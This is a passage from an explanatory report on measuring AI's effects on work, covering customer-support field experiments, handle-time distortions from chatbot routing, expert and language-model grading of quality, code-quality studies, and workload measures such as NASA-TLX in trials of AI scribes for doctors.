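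The tone of the chats improved a lot, but the net promoter score did not change. Perhaps customers who had more pleasant conversations were no more likely to recommend the agent, or perhaps a score of 80 leaves little room for improvement. The survey also reaches only some customers, while the tone measure covers every chat. A company that used only the survey would have missed a change that its agents experienced all day.

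The share of chats in which customers asked for a manager also fell by 0.9 percentage points, or 23% of the 3.8% average. The article also gives a baseline of about 6%, which would make the fall closer to 15%. These requests usually come from frustrated customers who doubt that the agent can help. Having fewer of them probably saves supervisors some time, which agents' hourly figures don't include.

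Staff turnover, a rough sign of how people feel about a job, also fell. Among agents with less than six months' experience, it dropped by 10 percentage points from 25%. The saving could be considerable, since the article cites industry estimates of $10,000 to $20,000 for each agent who leaves. But this is the weakest result. A person leaves only once, so agents can't be compared with their own past, and managers may have given the licences to people they expected to stay.

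### Suggestions at Alibaba

Some of the best recent evidence comes from a randomized experiment at Taobao, a shopping site run by the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution.

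Agents with access to the suggestions identified the problem 7.9% sooner, but the whole chat was only 1.1% shorter. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Alibaba judges whether an agent solved an issue by whether the customer comes back about it within three days, and the share who did so didn't change. These effects are small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. The estimated effects of actually using them are a 4.1% shorter chat and a rating 0.18 points higher.

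Customers were a little happier, although agents solved no more of their problems. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant didn't change Alibaba's rules on what an agent may offer. It could help an agent explain why a refund was refused, but it couldn't let the agent grant one. At the American software company, agents became much faster, but the customer score didn't change. The work there was also different. Diagnosing a technical fault can take most of a 40-minute chat, while Taobao's chats last about eight minutes and mostly concern returns, refunds and deliveries.

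As in the American study, weaker agents gained and the best ones lost. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth and cut them by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth. The estimated gain looks too large, though. Ratings for the lowest fifth with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, or 0.80 points, so the estimated effect of AI accounts for the whole rise. Some of those agents had presumably been unlucky in the previous four weeks, and their ratings would have recovered anyway. The loss at the top may also be exaggerated, because some of those agents may have been lucky.

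Some separate evidence suggests that the loss is real. Top agents who used the assistant spent about a quarter more time away in other customers' chats, although this estimate is only weakly significant. They replied more slowly, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. Because the assistant helps agents start the next chat faster, they may be neglecting the current one. If so, running more chats at once, which accounted for part of the 15% gain at the American company, can harm service in ways that chats per hour would not measure.

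*Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2026) reports another field experiment, at a company whose agents got AI reply suggestions on different dates. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, whose own trial comes next, report that the suggestions improved speed and customers' tone in some chats but did badly when the agent had to make up for an earlier failure.

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran randomised experiments with AI in seven parts of an online retailer's business, including customer service. They measured what customers bought, which avoids having to decide what counts as a resolved issue. The effect on sales ranged from nothing detectable to 16.3%. Sales are closer to what a retailer values than the number of chats, but they don't measure whether the support staff worked faster or under less strain.

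### When the AI answers the customer

In all of these support studies, a person decided what to send customers. In August 2024, Alibaba instead tested a system that talks to customers itself while a worker supervises. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. The company randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise the AI on standard requests and handle all other requests themselves. The remaining 345 handled every request themselves. Standard requests were only about 6% of the total.

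On those requests, chats were about 15% shorter with the AI, and customers' ratings were 0.41 points lower out of five. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again within a week about the same issue rose by 2.3 percentage points, which is statistically significant in an hour-by-hour analysis but not in the main one. On the requests the supervising workers handled themselves, chats became 1.8% shorter and ratings rose by 0.09, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare and switched between chats less.

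Across all requests, chats were about 3% shorter, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. That average combines very different experiences, depending on what happened to the 11,069 chats that the AI started.

| What happened to the chat | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Customer rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | no clear change |
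| Worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points, weak evidence |
| Software passed it on as too difficult | 44% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software passed it on because the customer was upset | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 points |

Each row compares the AI's chats with similar ones that workers handled entirely by hand. (Wang and colleagues give the changes in length as logarithms, and the table converts them to ordinary percentages.)

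Customers gave far lower ratings to chats that the AI finished alone, although they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the AI's style of communication. A company that measured only repeat contacts would conclude that the AI was fast and worked as well as its staff, while one that measured only ratings would probably switch it off. However, only about 17% of customers gave a rating, and they may not be typical.

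Chats that reached a worker after the AI had failed took longer than comparable chats that a worker handled from the start. Some of the extra time went on the failed attempt, and workers put less effort into chats with customers who were already angry. But the requests the AI failed on were probably also harder to begin with. The comparison matches chats on 12 characteristics, such as issue type and customer history, but matched chats can still differ a lot in difficulty.

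### Why handle time misleads once AI takes the easy cases

At the American software company, the tool helped agents with chats but didn't handle any itself. The company gave each customer to whichever agent was free, so agents with and without the tool got much the same mix of problems, and comparing their handle times was fair.

*Learning When to Automate* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a chatbot answers first and passes on to a person only the requests it can't resolve. IT helpdesks and bank fraud checks often work this way. The requests that reach people are then mostly the hard ones, which makes the staff look worse even if their work hasn't changed.

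Suppose a support team gets 100 requests a day. Sixty are easy, and an agent spends 5 minutes on each and succeeds 95% of the time. The other 40 are hard, and an agent spends 20 minutes on each and succeeds 65% of the time. The company then installs a chatbot that resolves 50 of the easy requests, and the agents work exactly as before.

| | Before the chatbot | After the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that reach a person | 100 | 50 |
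| Total minutes of human work | 1,100 | 850 |
| Average handle time | 11 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Share of those requests that people resolve | 83% | 71% |
| Resolutions per hour of human work | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Human minutes per incoming request | 11 | 8.5 |

Handle time rises by more than half and resolutions per hour fall by 45%, although the team needs 23% less working time to deal with the same customers. If the company also gives its agents an assistant that cuts hard chats from 20 minutes to 18, average handle time is 15.4 minutes. A manager comparing that with the original 11 minutes would think agents had slowed down by 40%, even though the assistant had made them faster.

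Average handle time can also fall when the chatbot gets worse, so a company that judged the system by handle time would record an improvement. Suppose the chatbot fails on 10 of the 50 easy requests, and those customers come back annoyed and take 10 minutes each. The agents' total work rises from 850 minutes to 950, but their average handle time falls from 17 minutes to just under 16, because these calls are shorter than the hard ones.

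The last row of the table avoids both mistakes by dividing all the human time, including supervision and repeat contacts, by all incoming requests, whether a person or the chatbot answered them. The measure is incomplete, because customers who give up after talking to a chatbot take up no staff time and would make the figure look better. The company would also need to follow up with a sample of the customers whose requests the chatbot closed.

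Comparing handle times within one type of request, such as refunds, can still mislead, because the requests that the software leaves for people are likely to take longer. At Alibaba, chats that the software passed to workers were 21% to 50% longer than similar chats that began with a worker. A company can get a cleaner comparison by sending a small random share of all requests straight to people. Alibaba's trial came close to this, because its control workers went on answering the standard requests by hand.

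## How can the quality of AI-assisted work be measured?

Customer support has a rough built-in test of quality, because a customer with an unsolved problem often comes back. Most office work has no such test. A market report may go unread for a month, and a wrong number in it may cost the company money a year later, when nobody remembers where it came from. Researchers who want to know whether AI improved this kind of work have to find someone to judge it.

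### Blinded experts

Usually, someone from the same occupation grades the work without knowing who had the AI tool. This blinding is needed because readers hold AI use against a writer. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) describes an experiment in which readers were told how much of a text AI had written. Of their 103 comments about the writer's laziness or lack of effort, 77 concerned texts described as at least half AI-written. Blinding can still fail if an experienced grader recognises a chatbot's style.

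Experts also disagree with one another. In the ChatGPT experiment by Noy and Zhang, the correlation between any two of the three graders was 0.44. Roughly speaking, 44% of the variation in single grades reflected something about the text that another grader would also notice. The rest was taste, mood and haste. Averaging several grades cancels some of this noise, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the improvement:

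$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between two graders' scores, $k$ is the number of graders, and $R_k$ is the reliability of their average score, meaning the share of variation in that average that comes from real differences between texts. With $r = 0.44$ and three graders, $R_k$ is 1.32 divided by 1.88, or about 0.70.

This kind of noise doesn't bias the gap in grade points between two groups, because a harsh grade is equally likely in either group. But it spreads the grades out, which makes a real gap harder to detect. Suppose an AI tool improves texts by half a standard deviation of their true quality, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect at the usual 5% level.

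| Graders per text | Reliability of the average | Effect as it appears in the grades | Writers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 SD | 143 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.42 SD | 90 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.47 SD | 71 |
| Perfect grading | 1.00 | 0.50 SD | 63 |

Going from one grader to three makes grades much more reliable, but going from three to ten helps much less. Having too few participants also makes results noisy, which is why Noy and Zhang's 15-minute test, with about 45 people in each group, was inconclusive. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.6 SD or larger, and they found 0.33 SD. Controlling for each person's first text raises that chance somewhat, but a small graded trial that finds no significant difference is still very weak evidence that quality stayed the same.

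The formula also assumes that graders make independent errors. If all three like confident, well-organised prose and none of them checks the figures, they will agree on the wrong grade, and the problem won't be visible in a reliability of 0.70. Reliability also depends on the texts. When most people hand in similar chatbot text, the texts differ less in quality, so the correlation between graders can fall even though they are as careful as before.

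Some researchers show a grader two texts written for the same brief and ask which is better. People find this easier than choosing between a 4 and a 5, so it can pick up small differences. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers the AI-assisted text. If grades follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.45 SD corresponds to the AI-assisted text winning about 62% of random pairs. But a win rate doesn't show whether either text was good enough to use. Putting the texts next to each other also makes an AI style easier to spot than it would be at work, where readers almost never see the alternative version.

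Grades of a finished text are also little help in understanding how people produced it. Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluations at Work*, point out that the product is often all researchers can observe in field experiments. They studied a financial valuation task and used shared wording and matching numbers to track how much of the AI model's material ended up in people's answers. Answers with more AI material were generally better, but the benefit depended on how coherent the model's replies were and how far they went beyond what the person already knew.

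### Can a language model do the grading?

Expert grades are expensive, and a company with 50,000 emails can't pay three people to read each one. A language model can grade them all using the same instructions.

The answer may then depend on which model the company picks. Dell and Rambachan's 2026 lecture, *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, describes a test in which researchers had several OpenAI models sort 10,000 US congressional bills by policy area, using differently worded instructions. The researchers then related the labels to facts such as the sponsor's party. Depending on the model and the wording, the estimated relationship changed in size, lost its statistical significance or reversed.

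Adding models helps less than adding people, because models learn from overlapping data and tend to make the same mistakes. On one collection of standard tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. Agreement among three models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people, and the Spearman-Brown formula would overstate the reliability of the models' average.

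Peer review is a hard test of AI's ability to judge quality, and the evidence from it isn't encouraging either. *Prestige over merit* (2025) summarises research that found only a weak correlation between language models' quality scores and human judgments. A separate analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs found that the ratings in reviews written entirely by AI were too close together to separate good papers from weak ones. Reviewers who had AI help were more lenient.

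Dell and Rambachan think the cleanest solution is to have experts grade a small random sample and use it to correct the model's grades:

$$\text{corrected average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - m_j)$$

The first term is the model's average grade $m$ over all $N$ texts. The second is the average difference between the expert's grade $h$ and the model's grade on the $n$ texts that both graded.

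For example, suppose a model grades 1,000 texts written with AI and 1,000 written without it, and the averages are 5.6 and 4.4. Experts then grade 100 random texts from each group. Their grades average 0.7 points below the model's on the AI-assisted texts and 0.2 points below on the others. The corrected averages are 4.9 and 4.2, so the gain shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.7. The experts have to grade texts from both groups because the gap between their grades and the model's differs between the groups. If the differences between expert and model grades have an SD of one point, the two samples add a margin of error of nearly 0.3 points to the estimated gain. The corrected result also can't be better than the experts' judgment, so careful graders with a detailed guide are worth the money.

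People may also write differently when a machine will evaluate their work. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote captions for either a human or ChatGPT to evaluate. Those with the ChatGPT evaluator wrote 251 characters on average in 85 seconds, compared with 229 in 94 seconds for those with the human evaluator, or about 21% more text per second. A firm that began using AI for grading in the same month as it gave staff an AI writing tool could therefore mistake the grader's effect for the tool's.

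### From grades to output per hour

Multiplying gains in speed and quality gives a single productivity figure, but that figure may mislead. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT cut the time per text by 40%, which means 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, times as many texts per hour. Grades rose by 18%, and 1.67 × 1.18 is 1.97, so quality-adjusted output appears to have nearly doubled.

That is only true if a text's value is proportional to its grade, so that a text graded 6 is worth twice as much as one graded 3. Nothing in the experiment supports this. The scale ran from 1 to 7. If it had run from 0 to 6, the same texts' grades would have risen from 2.8 to 3.5, an increase of 25% instead of 18%, and the adjusted figure would be 2.08.

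A buyer might care only whether a text is good enough to use. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with an SD of 1.5 points, about 21% of the control group's texts and 37% of the ChatGPT group's would earn at least a 5. For a client who uses only those texts, an hour of writing with ChatGPT would be worth 2.9 times as much as an hour without it.

| What a text is worth | Quality factor | Value per hour, compared with no AI |
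|---|---|---|
| The same whatever its grade | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Something only if it earns at least a 2 | 1.08 | 1.79 |
| In proportion to its grade, scale from 1 to 7 | 1.18 | 1.97 |
| In proportion to its grade, scale from 0 to 6 | 1.25 | 2.08 |
| Something only if it earns at least a 5 | 1.74 | 2.9 |

It is therefore better to report speed and quality separately, and to give a combined figure only when stating the assumption behind it. For writers whose first grades were high, and who got faster but no better, a factor of about 1.67 fits best.

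Willingness to pay is a more meaningful unit. If clients would pay 10% more for the AI-assisted texts, value per hour rises by a factor of 1.67 × 1.10, or about 1.83. For internal documents, a firm has to ask people what they would pay, and people answer hypothetical questions about money badly. Real markets give better data, but the price may reflect something other than usefulness. On Freelancer.com, for example, a well-written proposal became worth much less money to applicants once AI made it a weaker sign of a good freelancer.

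A third option is to estimate how long an unaided worker would need to reach the same quality. If writers without AI could earn a grade of 4.5 in 45 minutes, and ChatGPT users do it in 16, then ChatGPT users are 2.8 times as fast at equal quality. This method avoids any assumption about what a grade is worth, but it requires a separate experiment in which people work without AI for different lengths of time. It also doesn't work when extra time doesn't help, since some writers wouldn't earn a 4.5 even in a week.

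A simpler method fixes the quality in advance and measures only the time. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) gave 50 product designers and 50 product managers an app design and a picture of how it should look after an edit, such as a conversion to dark mode. A moderator stopped the clock only after checking that the participant's design matched the picture. Among people who completed the tasks, those with an AI design tool took about 20% less time, which is equivalent to completing 1.25 times as many tasks per hour. Most of the gain came from the managers, and the designers, analyzed separately, had no significant overall gain.

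The researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool, although an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. Leaving out people who didn't finish could also bias the comparison if the tool affected who finished. A matching test gives no credit for a design that is better than the picture, so this method suits work with a clear specification much more than open-ended work.

### Better writing around a wrong answer

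Blinded grading can fail badly when a fluent text contains a mistake that is hard to see. The best-known demonstration is an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, first described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023). *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

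Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly gave some of the consultants GPT-4. One set of 18 tasks was about a new shoe and included coming up with ideas, dividing up the market and writing publicity. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of these tasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster, and produced answers that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality.

In another task, consultants had to advise a company's chief executive on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed the task so that the spreadsheet suggested one answer, but details in the interview notes showed that another was right. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4. The AI users were also faster, and graders rated their recommendations as better written and argued, even when they were wrong.

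A firm that measured only speed and presentation would have recorded a gain on both kinds of task. The researchers caught the loss because they knew the right answer. Other studies can do the same by including some tasks with a checkable answer, preferably ones where the obvious answer is wrong. Current models are newer than GPT-4 and would probably solve the brand problem, but people will still give AI some tasks that it gets wrong with no visible sign of error.

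### Defects and rework in software

Hidden flaws are easiest to look for in software, because public projects keep a record of every change. Most studies use static analysis, in which a program scans code without running it and warns about suspicious patterns. It can also score the code's complexity, meaning how hard it is for a person to follow.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. As *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) summarises the results, development sped up a lot but only temporarily, while warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. The accumulated problems slowed later work. A newer study of autonomous coding agents, which write and change code with little supervision, found about 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity. Measuring only the first months after adoption would have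 captured the faster development but missed most of the harm.

It's less clear how much harm the warnings indicate. In the breakdown of 195,010 warnings in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, most of the new ones concerned style and maintainability, although security problems and other serious bugs also increased. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) cites a finding that 33.8% of static-analysis warnings have no link to any flaw in a program's overall structure. But *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (Gama, 2026) cites research in which projects with more warnings tended to have more real problems when the software ran.

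Counting warnings has the same weakness as counting reports, because a project with more code will usually get more of both. A project with twice the code and 30% more warnings has 35% fewer warnings per line. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) compares flaws relative to the amount of code across three periods: before language models, after their arrival, and since the arrival of coding agents. The median density of "code smells", patterns that suggest poor design, fell from 0.453 to 0.378 in Java projects and from 0.298 to 0.197 in Python projects. Other measures of maintainability changed little. Without a control group, these comparisons can't show that AI improved anything, but they don't fit a general decline in code quality.

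Warnings per line are useful for judging how carefully people write code, and the total number of warnings is useful for estimating how much someone will have to maintain. A company that triples its code with the same density of flaws has three times as many flaws to deal with.

A more direct method is to examine each AI-written change. To separate the AI's mistakes from existing ones, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) compares every affected file just before and after the change, and attributes a problem to the change only if it is new and on a line that the change touched. Showing that AI does worse than humans would require the same count for human changes. The method also can't detect a badly chosen feature that the AI coded cleanly.

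AI-assisted code can also shift work from one person to another. *A Few Pages of Markdown* cites research in which AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet a project's standards, and experienced core developers did most of the extra work. Measuring each developer's output would make the person who submitted the code look more productive and the person who repaired it look less productive.

Asking developers isn't a good substitute for measuring quality directly. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 48.4% of surveyed developers thought AI tools had improved their code and 9.7% thought they had made it worse. Logs of their work showed that the amount of debugging stayed stable among AI users and fell slightly among non-users. This evidence is inconclusive, since more debugging might mean more bugs or more careful checking, but it shows no sign of the improvement that developers reported. Following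 the same code for years to see how long repairs take would settle the question. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of the field, found that studies of maintainability often use static-analysis scores instead.

### The reader's time

The quality of a text can be measured without grading it, by looking at what its users do with it. Academic journals suit this method because editors decide on every submission. *More Versus Better* reports on *Organization Science*, where AI-assisted papers accounted for most of a surge in submissions. Editors there rejected 69.6% of mostly AI-written papers before review, compared with 43.7% of papers with little or no AI writing. They invited revisions for 3.2% of the mostly AI-written papers, compared with 11.9% of the other group. The gap in invitations is probably overstated, because many of the AI-written papers were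 recent and seem not to have had a decision yet.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose was linked to worse outcomes for AI-assisted papers, and the link also held in 28,000 referee reports from a large machine-learning conference.

Weak or hurried authors may simply use AI more. When the *Organization Science* task force compared papers by the same author with more and less AI writing, the difference in decisions was no longer statistically significant, though that could also be because too few authors had submitted several papers for a difference to show up. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) covers 69,209 health-informatics articles and concludes that AI-assisted writing isn't simply a marker of lower-quality scholarship. But those articles were all published, so editors had already filtered out many of the worst.

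Whatever the cause, weak papers make work for people whose time isn't counted in the authors' productivity figures, such as the editors who have to read enough of each one to reject it. The task force also found that the average abstract became much harder to read between January 2021 and January 2026, by 1.28 SD on a standard readability formula. AI-written abstracts had longer words and more jargon, though they were more specific and contained less hedging.

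Readability formulas are no substitute for testing text on readers. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) measured reading times for 496 pairs of texts, each a human original and an AI rewrite that kept the information as close as possible to the original's. People spent longer on each word of the rewrites, and the increase tended to be larger the more a rewrite had shortened the original. They still finished the rewrites slightly sooner because the rewrites were shorter.

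This is good news for someone who uses AI to tighten a draft, but it doesn't cover a writer who has an AI expand three bullet points into two pages that colleagues must then read. In that case the number of readers matters most. If an email saves its writer 11 minutes but takes each of 20 recipients an extra minute to read, the organisation loses nine minutes overall. A researcher could measure the extra reading time by timing a few recipients as they look for the information they need.

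### Are quality gains what the counts miss?

People who think output counts understate AI's benefits often say the counts miss gains in quality. Coupé and Wu's 45 studies, which showed an average gain of about 17%, can be used to test this because some measured quantity and others measured quality. If AI mostly improved quality, the studies that measured quality should show large effects.

In Coupé and Wu's estimates, AI tools improved quality less than quantity on average. With other features of the studies held constant, the gain was 22.5% for quantity and 8.0% for quality. The interval runs from about 12% to 33% for quantity and from about −5% to 21% for quality, so the quality gain could be zero. The 14.5-percentage-point difference isn't statistically significant either, which is why they call the evidence weak.

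Percentages are also a poor way to compare quantity and quality, since the percentage change in a grade depends on where the scale starts. Coupé and Wu repeated the analysis with a correlation-based measure, which avoids this problem and let them use many more estimates. The difference between the two then almost disappeared.

AI can therefore improve quality as well as speed, but the results are hard to reconcile with a large quality gain missing from most output counts. Counts that don't measure quality can miss losses as easily as gains. Quality rose a lot for weaker writers and support agents, stayed flat or fell for the best ones, and fell on tasks that the AI got wrong. *AI and jobs* also cites a study in which skilled creative workers who let AI do most of the writing produced worse work.

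The variation is just as wide in programming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 16 estimates of AI's effect on programmers' productivity and finds an average gain of 0.33 SD, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The true effects vary across studies with an SD of about 0.47, which is larger than the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, AI would lower productivity in about a quarter of settings. A company therefore can't infer its own quality effect from an average like this and has to measure it.

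Even a careful measurement of quality can miss the benefit of AI help, which may be that the work is less demanding. In a writing experiment in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people with AI help produced texts of about the same judged quality as people without it, but rated the work about 0.9 points less demanding on a seven-point scale.

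## Does AI make work less mentally demanding, and how can that be measured?

Economists treat effort as a burden on the worker, so a writer who produces the same four reports with less strain is better off. The employer may benefit later. In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), a review of 21 studies of AI tools for health workers, Gong, Bang and Lee point out that a heavy mental workload predicts medical errors, burnout and resignations. A less tired worker may also keep up good work for more hours. Output per hour in the month the tool arrives reflects none of these benefits, so researchers have to measure effort directly.

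### Asking people how hard the work was

The best-known instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA developed in the 1980s for people such as pilots. Right after a task, a person rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a higher number means a heavier load on all six scales.

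In the original scoring, the person also looks at every possible pair of the six scales and picks the one that contributed more to the load. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times a person picks a scale becomes its weight:

$$\text{load} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rating on scale $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Many researchers skip the pairs and simply average the six ratings. Suppose a writer rates one report written alone and another written with an AI assistant.

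| Scale | Weight | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | 3 | 70 | 40 |
| Performance | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Effort | 4 | 65 | 45 |
| Frustration | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| **Weighted score** | | 58 | 48 |
| **Plain average** | | 46 | 38 |

The weighted total load falls by about 17%, although mental demand rises, perhaps because checking the draft takes concentration. Publishing only the total would hide that rise. To save time, some researchers average only mental demand, temporal demand and effort, which would turn the same answers into a 23% fall. Gong and colleagues found that 16 of their 21 studies used the NASA-TLX or a version derived from it, but only seven used all six scales, so percentage changes from different studies are often not comparable.

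A bigger problem is that a low effort rating can mean either that the work was easy or that the person wasn't trying. A writer who pastes in a chatbot's text without reading it will truthfully report very little effort. Researchers need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as the quality of the text or whether she can explain it afterwards.

More effort can also go with better work. In a Microsoft experiment, *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, one group had extra controls that made them set goals and divide up the task before the AI wrote anything. They wrote better briefs, kept some of the advantage on the second brief without the controls, and seemed to remember the topics better three days later. But they rated the AI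 as less helpful and more demanding, so a company choosing between the two versions by effort ratings would have picked the one that produced worse briefs.

Researchers can also ask a single question. The Paas scale, common in studies of learning, has people rate their mental effort from 1 to 9. It takes seconds, so people can answer it after every task, but one rating can't separate time pressure from concentration. Single questions in surveys are often weaker, because people have to compare the present with a remembered past. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, 70% of the 141 who used an AI note-taking tool thought it had reduced their cognitive workload during consultations, and 2% thought it had increased it. The 141 did not include any doctors who had found the tool tiring and stopped using it.

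Ratings of single tasks don't capture the effect on the whole day. If an assistant makes each support chat easier and the agent then handles more chats, every rating can improve while the agent goes home just as tired. Researchers can address this by sending short questions to people's phones several times a day, so that people also rely less on memory. But the questions interrupt work, and people probably ignore them most when they are busiest, which makes busy days look easier than they were.

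Other methods don't rely on people's opinions. In a laboratory, researchers can ask a writer to press a key whenever a tone sounds. If she reacts slowly, the writing is probably taking up most of her attention. A quick reaction is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the writing is easy or that she is bored and has stopped thinking about it. In a workplace, researchers can measure how much speed and accuracy decline over a shift, and whether they decline less for people with the tool. Support centres already have the records for this. However, an AI tool can hide tiredness, since an exhausted agent can still send a well-written reply suggested by the tool.

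### Trials of AI note-taking for doctors

The strongest evidence on mental effort comes from medicine. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor edits and signs. The electronic record system logs how long the doctor spends on notes, so researchers can compare that time with the mental load doctors report.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a randomised trial at UCLA with 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties. From November 2024 to early January 2025, a third had Microsoft's DAX Copilot scribe, a third had a competing scribe, Nabla, and a third worked as usual. Task load was the total score on four questions adapted from the NASA-TLX. The table gives changes relative to the doctors without a scribe, with 95% intervals.

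| Measure | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which doctors used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Time spent on notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load, 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

With DAX, task load fell by a tenth of the scale, although doctors spent almost as long on their notes as before. A hospital that measured only time saved would have missed this benefit. DAX may have saved some time, since the interval for the change in note time extends to −9.4%. But the measured saving is too small to explain much of the drop in task load, which may have come from doctors not having to type and remember details while talking to a patient.

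The doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and people who like a new tool may rate all their work as easier. The log of minutes doesn't depend on their ratings. The trial's main outcome was time, and the article presents the improvements in load and exhaustion as findings that larger trials need to confirm.

*Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load* found a much larger effect. Forty clinicians at a US academic institution each worked one clinic session with an AI scribe and a comparable one without, in random order, and rated mental demand, time pressure and effort after each. Gong and colleagues report that the total of the three ratings was 221 without the scribe and 118 with it, a drop of about 34 points per question on a 100-point scale, compared with about 10 at UCLA.

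Much of the difference could come from how often people used the tools. If DAX only had an effect in the third of visits where doctors used it, scores for those visits would have fallen by about 30 points per question. The smaller study's estimate could also be too high, because clinicians who have just had a scribe for a session may find ordinary note-writing harder by contrast.

Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a longer trial at the University of Wisconsin's health system, with a staggered rollout of an AI scribe to 66 practitioners in random order. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, with an interval from −0.62 to −0.25, and that practitioners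 spent about 22 fewer minutes (0.36 hours) a day on notes.

Practitioners also appeared to save half an hour a day of work outside working hours. When Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 3% of daily records, this shrank to about 11 minutes, with an interval that just reaches zero. The saving on notes remained in a similar check. The fall in exhaustion didn't fade during the 24 weeks, which counts against the idea that it was only excitement about a new tool. But according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), the last group started in week 13, so from then on there was no group without a scribe for comparison.

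In interviews after the trial, ten of the participants described paying more attention to the patient and feeling less stress. That fits the DAX result, since a doctor can be less strained during a visit without finishing the note any sooner.

Larger studies without random assignment also found small time savings. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises one that followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, or about 3% of the day. Clinicians often believe they save far more. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot at one medical group, most users reported saving hours every week outside clinic time, but the system logged an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes. Their perceived workload fell,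 but burnout didn't change significantly. If people overestimate the time a tool saves, they may also overestimate how much it eases their workload.

The two randomised trials are much better evidence on burnout than the simple before-and-after studies. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of users with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days, but it had no control group. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) gave 160 clinicians two scribes in turn. Burnout fell with both, but everyone had a scribe, so the trial can't separate the tools' effect from other changes in those months. After-hours work on records hardly changed.

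Gong and colleagues pooled the scribe studies and found lower burnout on average. But their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new hospital would probably lie, runs from a 94% fall in the odds of burnout to a nearly fourfold rise, because only three studies measured burnout in a comparable way. Most participants were volunteers who adopted the tools early, and colleagues who dislike such tools might get less relief.

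### Checking is also work

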